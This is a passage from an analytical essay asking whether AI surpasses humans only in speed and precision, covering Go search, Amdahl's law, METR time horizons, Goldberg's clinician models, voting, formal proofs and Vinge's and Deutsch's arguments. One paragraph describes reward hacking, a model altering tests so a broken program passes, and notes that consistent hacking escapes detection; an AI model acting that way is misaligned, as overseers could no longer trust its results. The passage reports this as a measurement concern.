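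The half of the paradox about seeing is out of date. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs very well, and self-driving cars have to recognise moving ones in traffic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that these cars operate on a mass scale and have promising early safety records.

The half about movement still largely holds. According to the same report, other robots struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged to suit them. A traditional factory robot can weld the same joint all day because engineers make sure each part arrives in the same position. Its precision wouldn't help it fold laundry, because a shirt is crumpled differently each time.

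*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that its language model Fable 5.2 can control robots even in tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Anthropic's video shows robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. This is good evidence that some of what a model learns elsewhere carries over to movement. But a demonstration doesn't show how often a robot fails, and simulated objects may behave more predictably than real ones.

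Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines acquire reasoning before physical skills, and it doesn't imply that they can't acquire both. Another reason for this order today is that physical skill is much harder to learn from text than reasoning is.

Whether robots' present clumsiness counts against the matching claim depends on whether controlling a hand is a cognitive ability. The brain certainly does this work, and Story would count it. Chen and colleagues wouldn't, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. His case shows that a person can be highly intelligent without being able to move, but it doesn't show that skilled movement takes no intelligence. Wozniak's coffee test measures that skill well, because the robot has to find the mugs in an unfamiliar kitchen and then pick one up without breaking it.

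## What greater speed adds and what it cannot add

Suppose a robot passes Wozniak's coffee test but takes all day to make one cup. Its owners could make it "faster" in three senses. They could fit a processor that carries out more operations per second. They could get the robot to finish a cup sooner. Or they could buy fifty robots and get fifty cups a day, though each cup would still take all day.

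*Operation speed* is the number of elementary steps a machine carries out each second. *Completion time* is how long it takes to finish one task. *Throughput* is how much work all the copies of a machine do in a given time. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. A faster processor will hardly help a robot that spends most of the day moving its arm, and it won't make water boil sooner. People who say AI will be faster than humans usually mean completion time, but the numbers they quote are often operation speeds.

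### Neurons and clock speeds

A nerve cell can fire roughly 200 times a second, while a computer chip's clock ticks about two billion times a second, so the chip seems ten million times faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes this ratio among the advantages of digital minds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter. The ratio is a reasonable comparison of the parts, but it is a poor measure of how fast a whole system thinks.

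The brain does most of its work in parallel. A person can recognise a face in half a second, which leaves time for at most 100 neurons to fire one after another. No chip could do much in 100 clock cycles. The brain can because billions of its cells work at the same time, and each combines signals from about a thousand others before it fires.

A tick of the clock also achieves less than it seems to. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked through the figures for the AI chips of the time. A tick lasts about a billionth of a second, but merely fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and an efficient multiplication takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and each multiplication needs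 the result of the one before. One token therefore takes about

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens a second. This is not much faster than people read. The chip can work on many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so its throughput is far higher, but no single user gets an answer sooner because of that.

Erdil went too far in concluding that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, because people can't write as fast as they read. A commenter on the post estimated that a quick typist produces about one word a second and a model about 20. That gives models a real advantage in completion time, though one far smaller than a factor of ten million.

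Future systems could be much faster. An engineer in the same discussion calculated that a network could run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection had its own circuit, which would take over 2,000 times as much hardware as usual. Another participant found this speculative, partly because signals need time to cross so much hardware.

### One fast mind or many

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in at home by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. In a year, the jailers would do about half a minute's worth of thinking, and he had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

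Bostrom's *speed superintelligence* is nearly the same idea, a system that can do what a human mind can, but much faster. He distinguishes it from *collective superintelligence*, made up of many smaller minds working together, and from *quality superintelligence*, which is better than a human mind in some way other than speed or numbers. A speed superintelligence finishes each task quickly, whereas a collective one mainly gets more tasks done in a given time.

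A fast mind can usually do whatever a comparable group can, because it can do each member's job in turn, but the reverse isn't always true. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. In a long calculation where each line depends on the last, nine of the ten would have nothing to do. Groups of people do benefit from knowing different things, an advantage that ten copies of one program lack unless someone gives them different information or instructions.

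*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team across 260 configurations, all with the same tools and total amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in a game, where each step had to fit the earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent has access to its whole history, but members of a team have to compress their information into messages, which use up computing that could have gone into the task.

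Kim and colleagues kept the total computing fixed, so their results show the disadvantages of splitting work among agents. More agents could still be useful to someone who can pay for more computing.

### Better moves before the deadline

Greater speed increases ability when there is a deadline. A chess player who can examine more possible sequences of moves before the clock runs out will find better moves, even if she knows no more about chess than her opponent.

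Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much this helps in their 2017 paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. The program's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network repeatedly. It follows a promising move and the likely replies, evaluates the resulting position, and goes back to try something else, returning most often to the moves that are turning out well.

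The researchers rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The program's rating was 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest, without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds before each move. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means the version without search would win fewer than one game in 100,000. Both versions used the same network and so had the same knowledge of Go. On a computer too slow to search in five seconds, the program would have played like the weaker version.

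This supports the speed-and-precision claim, but another comparison in the paper counts against it. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also had five seconds a move. It ran on 48 of Google's AI chips and was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero ran on four and was rated 1,446 points higher, so its advantage came from a better method and better training, not from more computing during the game.

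But the training also depended on speed. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Someone who played a game every hour, day and night, would need about 3,300 years to play that many. The program kept what it had learned even when it had no time to search, so fast practice had improved its judgement. This makes the chess and Go cases hard to settle, because a program's strength can come from speed during the game, speed during training, or a better way of using either. The strongest programs combine all three.

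Language models can also use extra time. A model can write out its reasoning, try something, check the result and start again, and a faster machine gets through more of this before a deadline. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as tests usually allow. The UK's AI Security Institute, which did this research, reports in its summary, *More compute, more capability*, that going from one million to ten million tokens raised results on software tasks by about 25%. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours.

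Some of these gains depend on generous conditions. In part of the research, the model received feedback from the test software on whether each answer was right and could keep trying, up to 999 times. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but most work doesn't provide such feedback.

Extra tokens made little difference on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors. Every model had stopped improving by the time it reached its usual token budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. This makes sense, because generating more answers helps only if the agent can tell which are better. A longer list of possible diagnoses, for example, doesn't help a doctor who can't judge which is more likely.

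Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small models on 60 problems from a mathematics competition. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, then fell. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found a large gain from switching reasoning on but very little from allowing more of it. At a medium setting, the models it tested used only 7% to 20% of the tokens available to them.

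### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, announced in September 2026, shows what throughput can do when the work can be checked. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

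OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's researchers assigned groups of agents to different versions of the question. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always behaves well, and others that it can break down. The researchers encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and collected and passed on the most useful ideas. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed even if the outside force acting on it is smooth. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The work cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

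Most of the speed came from running many agents at once, since the individual agents weren't especially fast. Together they produced about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, close to Erdil's estimate for the chips of 2024. Their combined working time would then be 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

A single agent might not have found the proof in 100 years, and 10,000 copies of an older model might not have found it at all. The agents ran on a new model that OpenAI considers significantly more capable than Astra, and they had a human idea to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to produce infinite speeds by combining an endless series of well-behaved solutions, though the outside force in their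 construction wasn't smooth. To find out how much the number of agents contributed, someone would have to give the same problem and head start to the same number of copies of a weaker model.

Credit for the result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from related work that he and Alpöge did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before it was public.

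### A million times faster, twenty more parcels

Some problems, like the intractable ones in van Rooij and colleagues' argument, take so much more work as they get bigger that even an enormous gain in speed makes little difference. Suppose a bicycle courier can carry 20 kilograms and wants to choose the best-paying load from 40 parcels, each with its own weight and fee. She can take or leave each parcel, so there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs about 18 minutes to check them all.

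Every extra parcel doubles the number of loads. Twenty doublings multiply it by 2<sup>20</sup>, slightly more than a million. A computer a million times faster could therefore deal with 60 parcels instead of 40 in 18 minutes.

A better method helps much more than a faster computer. If the parcels weigh whole numbers of grams, the computer can take them one at a time and keep a table of the best-paying load for each total weight up to 20,000 grams. With 60 parcels, this takes 60 × 20,000 = 1.2 million steps, which the original computer finishes in about a thousandth of a second.

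Many puzzles have no known shortcut that avoids the doubling and still guarantees the best answer, but people and machines seldom need the best answer. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to choose the few continuations in Go worth examining, because examining all of them would be hopeless at any speed. Extra speed is very useful when a searcher already has a good idea where to look, but adds little otherwise.

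### Waiting for the world

Another limit applies to work that includes waiting. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on thinking and 10 on waiting for something to happen. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, and the project takes 10.9 days. That is about nine times faster overall. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so no gain in thinking speed can make it more than 10 times faster. In general, if a fraction *w* of the time is waiting and the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

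1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run faster.

Medical research involves a lot of waiting. A trial that measures whether patients are still alive after five years has to follow them for five years. A drug might take ten years to develop, with four years of designing, analysing and writing, and six of waiting for patients to join the trials and for the treatment to work or fail. An AI that thought 100 times faster would cut the four years to about two weeks, but development would still take just over six years, which is only about 1.7 times faster.

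In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to forecasts of sudden progress. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that anyone clever enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. An AI that did nothing but think, he argues, would have "thoughts but not results". Nobody could work out how cells age by reading and reflecting on everything published on the subject, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, and cells age at their own pace. Kelly adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

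Kelly is right about the drug trial, but his objection matters less when the work involves less waiting, and mathematics involves almost none. OpenAI's agents needed computers and electricity, but no experiments, and they finished in under four days.

Even when a trial can't be shortened, researchers can save time by running several at once. Suppose one candidate drug in ten works, and each trial takes six years. If researchers test one candidate at a time, they will need 60 years on average to find a drug that works. If they test ten at once, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one in six years, though they need ten times as many patients. The drug probably arrives decades earlier this way.

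Simulation could reduce the number of trials needed. Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen instead of trying everything out in the world. He expected a similar step when machines run such simulations at much higher speeds. If a simulation ruled out enough bad candidates that half of the rest worked, finding one that worked by testing them one at a time would take 12 years on average instead of 60.

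Kelly anticipated this reply. He accepts that people will simulate cells, but says they will have to test the simulations against real cells, which takes as long as the cells take. He is right, but researchers don't have to repeat the whole test every time they use the simulation. AlphaFold illustrates both points. It predicts protein shapes far faster than laboratories can measure them, but it learned to do so from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring.

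### Speeding up the agent or its surroundings

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) considers what happens when an agent, its environment, or both are sped up. For example, the agent could be a doctor, and the environment her patients and the laboratory.

If everything in a hospital runs twice as fast, a doctor there makes the same decisions in half the time. She doesn't notice the change unless she can see a clock outside the hospital.

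If the environment speeds up but the doctor does not, test results arrive sooner. She has more information for each decision but less time to think. This can be an improvement, but only if she can keep up with the results.

If the doctor speeds up but nothing else does, she has longer to think about each result. Her decisions should get better, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. After a while she has learned all she can from the last blood test and has to wait for the next one.

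An AI that runs a drug trial is in the same position as the fast doctor, because it still has to wait for patients to respond to the treatment. The rules of Go, by contrast, are simple enough to run inside a computer, so AlphaGo Zero's environment sped up along with the program, and it could play 29 million games in 40 days. This helps explain why machines overtook people so decisively at board games. It also suggests that speed will add most where a computer can simulate the environment accurately, as it can for much of mathematics and programming, and least where the answer can only come from the real world.

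Hutter argues that faster hardware doesn't necessarily mean more intelligence. If two programs always give the same answers, it is doubtful that the faster one is more intelligent. But many AI programs, including AlphaGo Zero's search, are *anytime algorithms*, which can give an answer whenever they are stopped and a better one if they run longer. Two copies of such a program running on computers of different speeds with the same deadline will give different answers, and the faster copy's will usually be better. He concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

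A program can easily learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. After that, a faster computer can only play the same perfect game sooner, so "only faster" describes it fully. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching to the end of every game would take far too long, so extra speed can still produce better moves. Calling the stronger of the two versions of AlphaGo Zero "only faster" is accurate in that they differ only in how much they search before moving, but it leaves out that the stronger version would almost never lose to the other.

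## What greater precision adds and what it cannot add

The everyday belief is that machines are precise as well as fast. Precision is only consistency, so a clock that always runs ten minutes fast is precise. It isn't *accurate*, because accuracy means being close to the right answer. A machine can also be accurate without being precise, though people often treat the two as one quality.

### Two archers

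Two archers each shoot four arrows at a target. The first archer's arrows land 9, 11, 9 and 11 centimetres to the right of the centre. The second archer's all land 6 centimetres from the centre, two to the left and two to the right. The first archer is much more precise, but the second is more accurate, because all her arrows are nearer the centre.

Statisticians often measure accuracy by the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared misses. It always divides into two parts:

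mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

*Systematic error* is in the same direction every time, so repetition and averaging don't remove it. Here it is the archer's average miss. *Variance*, the measure of scatter, is the average squared distance between each arrow and the archer's average. The first archer's average miss is 10 centimetres and each arrow lands 1 centimetre from that average, so her mean squared error is 10² + 1² = 101. The second archer's misses average zero and each arrow lands 6 centimetres from that average, so the mean squared error is 0² + 6² = 36.

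The equation holds because each miss is the average miss plus some deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the square of the average miss, the square of the deviation, and twice the product of the two. Deviations to the left balance deviations to the right, so the products add up to zero.

Greater precision reduces only the variance. A perfectly steady hand would cut the second archer's error from 36 to 0, but the first archer's only from 101 to 100, and she would have to change her aim to reduce it further.

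### Clinicians and the formulas that imitate them

Human judgement is often inconsistent. A clinician who reads the same file on two days may reach different conclusions because he was bored or tired on one of them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether removing this inconsistency would make clinicians more accurate.

Goldberg used data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had filled in a personality questionnaire that produced 11 scores. From these scores alone, 29 clinical psychologists had rated every patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplied each score by a fixed weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients'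 diagnoses to choose them, so any medical knowledge in the formulas came from the psychologists' ratings.

Twenty-five of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they did better than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons.

The improvement was small, though. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The typical formula reached 0.31, and the best possible weighting of the same 11 scores reached 0.46. Imitating the psychologists with perfect consistency therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between their ratings and the best weighting.

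Goldberg's mathematics explains why. When a formula copies a clinician, its correlation with the diagnoses is the best weighting's correlation, 0.46, multiplied by a measure of how closely the clinician's weighting matches the best one. That measure averaged 0.68, which gives an average correlation of 0.31. Applying the clinician's weighting more consistently doesn't change either number. Most of the remaining shortfall came from clinicians relying too much on some scores and too little on others, and a formula that copies them has the same fault.

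Even the small gain may not be due to steadiness alone. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that weighted sums with random weights also did better than human judges, provided each piece of evidence counted in the right direction. Those weights didn't come from anyone's judgement, so the sums can't have done better by making someone's judgement steadier. Adding up the evidence may be a better method than weighing it in one's head. If so, part of the formula's advantage comes from its method rather than from greater speed or precision.

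The same doubt applies to the wider evidence. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed procedure. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. This is strong evidence that fixed procedures often beat experts at combining information. But researchers usually fit such procedures to what happened to earlier patients, which corrects systematic error as well as scatter.

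A formula that beats an expert may still predict poorly. In a later paper by Dawes, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the students. A formula's correlation was about twice as high, which still left most of the differences between students unexplained.

### One slip in a hundred steps

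Small reductions in the chance of error at each step matter much more in long tasks. A system's *reliability* is the probability that it completes a task without a fatal error, meaning an uncorrected error that ruins the result. If each step independently has a probability *p* of a fatal error, the reliability over *n* steps is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
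|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

On any single step, a system that is right 99% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that is right 99.9% of the time. Yet the second can attempt tasks of 1,000 steps that are hopeless for the first. Making fewer mistakes could therefore be enough to let a machine do things that no person can, much as extra speed lets a chess program find moves it would otherwise miss.

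Precision isn't enough for this. A robot that always leaves out the fortieth screw is perfectly precise and never builds a sound table.

AI agents seem to have trouble with long chains of steps. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for any one step. METR measures this by the length of task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the *80% time horizon* is the same for an 80% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these horizons measure difficulty. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person.

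A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but only a little over one hour at 80%. Horizons at both levels have grown rapidly since then. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from later in the spring, reached four hours at 80%, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's headline figures normally refer to 50% success, and few employers would accept work that fails half the time unless they could easily spot the failures.

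### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in a 2025 paper, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

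On this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An AI that could do 40-hour tasks half the time could do 13-hour tasks 80% of the time, 35-minute tasks 99% of the time, and tasks of about three and a half minutes 99.9% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

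Where data exist, the fit is only rough. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's estimate. But METR's estimate depends heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which is closer to Ord's ratio. Several other curves, including one that lets the failure rate change during a task, predicted the results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well. The measurements are also very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

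OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, doubling the length would square the chance of success, giving about 21% for the longer tasks instead of 35%.

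The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips couldn't produce this pattern, because a model with an even chance on every task would pass all of six attempts at only one task in 64. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore systematic, since the model can do some tasks and can't do others. Ord's model is a useful warning about how much harder a 99% success rate is to reach than 50%, but it treats all failures as random.

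AI is also less reliable when the work is messy. Naam argues from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's chart would put that length at roughly six to nine hours. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each project. A specialist who knows the project well might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Naam thinks most of the remaining gap reflects the messiness of real work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

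### Votes and proofs

A system that makes random errors can become more reliable by checking its work. The simplest check is a majority vote. Suppose a program gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and its errors on separate tries are independent. If it tries three times and gives the majority answer, it will be wrong only when at least two tries are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

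If a machine does every step three times and takes the majority answer, a 1% error rate per step falls to about 0.03%. Its chance of completing a 100-step task without an error then rises from 37% to 97%. This takes three times as much work, so a fast machine can use its speed to become more reliable.

If all three tries share the same mistakes, however, voting leaves the error rate at 10%. Voting would not help GPT-5 on the third of tasks that it always fails. When most tries are wrong, voting raises the error rate. With a 60% error rate per try, the majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

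The average of the ratings by Goldberg's 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings brought no further improvement, probably because averaging had already removed most of the scatter. But the average was still well below 0.46. The psychologists shared some misconceptions, and averaging cannot correct for a score that all 29 overrate. Copies of a single AI model have even more in common, because they all learned from the same data.

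A proof can be a much stronger check than a vote. For software, someone first states, in an unambiguous language, what the program must never do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program never does it, and a separate program, the *proof checker*, accepts each line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The author can be unreliable, because the checker rejects faulty proofs and the author can try again. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time, while a majority vote among them would be useless because most of them would be wrong.

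Anthropic and its partner Theorem used this method on 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on. Anthropic reported in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for all of them, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work has historically taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

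Testing a program shows only that it worked on the inputs someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every input of a given kind. But a proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. One of Anthropic's results shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. The library could satisfy this and still give wrong answers.

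### Exact computers and inexact models

A language model can give different answers to the same question, even though it runs on a precise computer. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The operator can remove most of this variation by setting the model to always choose the most probable token. That makes the model more precise but not necessarily more accurate. If it gives the wrong year for a battle, it will give the same wrong year every time.

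Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test lets a model decline to answer. The firm takes all the questions that the model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

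The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". Its October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All of these models run on chips that do arithmetic exactly, so that exactness can't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses about fifteen times as often as Gemini 4 Argon.

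A rate of 59% means that the model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't know, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that knows 900 of the answers and guesses wrong on 59% of the others gives 59 wrong answers. One that knows only 400 and guesses wrong on 11% of the others gives 66. The first model has a much higher rate but makes fewer false statements. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

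A model that responds "I don't know" when it lacks a reliable answer is useful to people who depend on it, because they learn when to look elsewhere. To do this, the model has to distinguish reliable answers from ones that merely sound likely. Greater consistency doesn't provide that ability, since a model can produce the same unsupported answer every time.

### A wrong goal, a shared bias and no agreed answer

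Precision can make things worse when a system has the wrong goal. METR's staff check their test results for *reward hacks*, in which a model earns a passing score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the faulty program passes. If it did this only occasionally, someone comparing several attempts might notice that they disagreed, but if it did this every time, the results would be consistent and the comparison would not reveal that none of the programs worked.

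A bias that people share can pass into a machine that learns from them. If managers have always overrated applicants from one university, a program trained on their decisions will probably do the same. Its judgements won't vary from day to day as the managers' do, but an applicant from elsewhere who might have been lucky with one manager will face the same bias at every company that uses the program. Correcting the bias requires evidence other than the managers' judgements, such as how well the people they hired did the job.

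Sometimes there is no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether a finished piece of work is any good. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Any such score depends on whose opinion of the arguments is used as the standard. The archers' equation has the same limitation, because calculating an average miss requires knowing where the centre of the target is.

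Consistency can still be worth having in such cases. One judge might give two years in prison and another five for the same offence, and a machine that gave everyone the same sentence would remove that unfairness. But if half the public thinks two years is right and the other half thinks five, giving everyone three and a half doesn't settle which half is mistaken.

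## Whether anything is left over once speed and precision are granted

Suppose engineers could make a human mind as fast and precise as they liked without changing anything else about it. If AI's only advantages over humans would be speed and precision, then no machine could do anything that this improved mind couldn't.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". Presumably it wouldn't. The dog might learn to recognize many more smells, but it wouldn't work out that the earth goes round the sun. Vinge used the comparison to explain "strong superhumanity", his term for a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed. He thought the difference would be profound, but found it hard to describe.

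Bostrom's *quality superintelligence* is a similar idea, a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he explains it by comparing people with other animals, and people who have some mental ability with people who lack it. For example, someone who can't tell one tune from another may not learn to by listening for longer. Perhaps there are also abilities that no human has ever had and that more time wouldn't give us.

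Vinge's argument has four steps:

1. A dog's mind would not reach human insights at any speed.
2. So some differences between minds are not differences in speed.
3. Some possible machine differs from people in the way that people differ from dogs.
4. So that machine could do things that a human mind could not do at any speed.

The first premise is untested, since nobody has sped up a dog, but it is very plausible, and the second step follows from it. The third is less secure, because dogs are evidence only of minds below ours. Bostrom gives it some support in *Superintelligence*, where he suggests that people are probably about the least intelligent creatures that could start a technological civilisation, since the first species to reach that level would start one. This makes it unlikely that evolution stopped at the best possible mind. But a better mind might still be better only because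 it was faster and remembered more.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems supports the matching claim, thinks no mind could surpass people's in kind. He calls people *universal explainers* because he thinks they can come to understand anything that any mind can. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, he argues, then parts of the world have no explanation that people could ever follow, an idea he considers no better than a belief in the supernatural.

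The universality argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every mind, however advanced, works by running a program.
2. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any program.
3. So a person could reach any result that any mind could reach.
4. So no mind can be superior to a human one except in speed and memory.

Deutsch can agree with Vinge that a dog's mind wouldn't reach human insight just by running faster. A pocket calculator that ran a million times faster still wouldn't play chess, because its makers gave it no way to run a new program. A universal computer can run new programs, and later computers add only speed and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold, which people have crossed and dogs haven't, while Vinge thinks there may be further thresholds above ours.

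### Finding a method and carrying it out

The universality argument goes wrong at step 3. Step 2 applies to someone who already has the program, but somebody has to find it first. A student who can check every line of a proof couldn't necessarily have come up with it.

With unlimited time, the difference disappears, because anyone can find a proof by trying everything. Suppose mathematicians write proofs in an alphabet of 50 symbols. A clerk could list every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, and test each against the rules of proof. The clerk would eventually reach every proof. But each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by 50, so extra speed helps even less than it did with the courier's parcels. A clerk who worked a million times faster would reach proofs only three or four symbols longer in the same time, and even a proof of a thousand symbols would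 remain out of reach.

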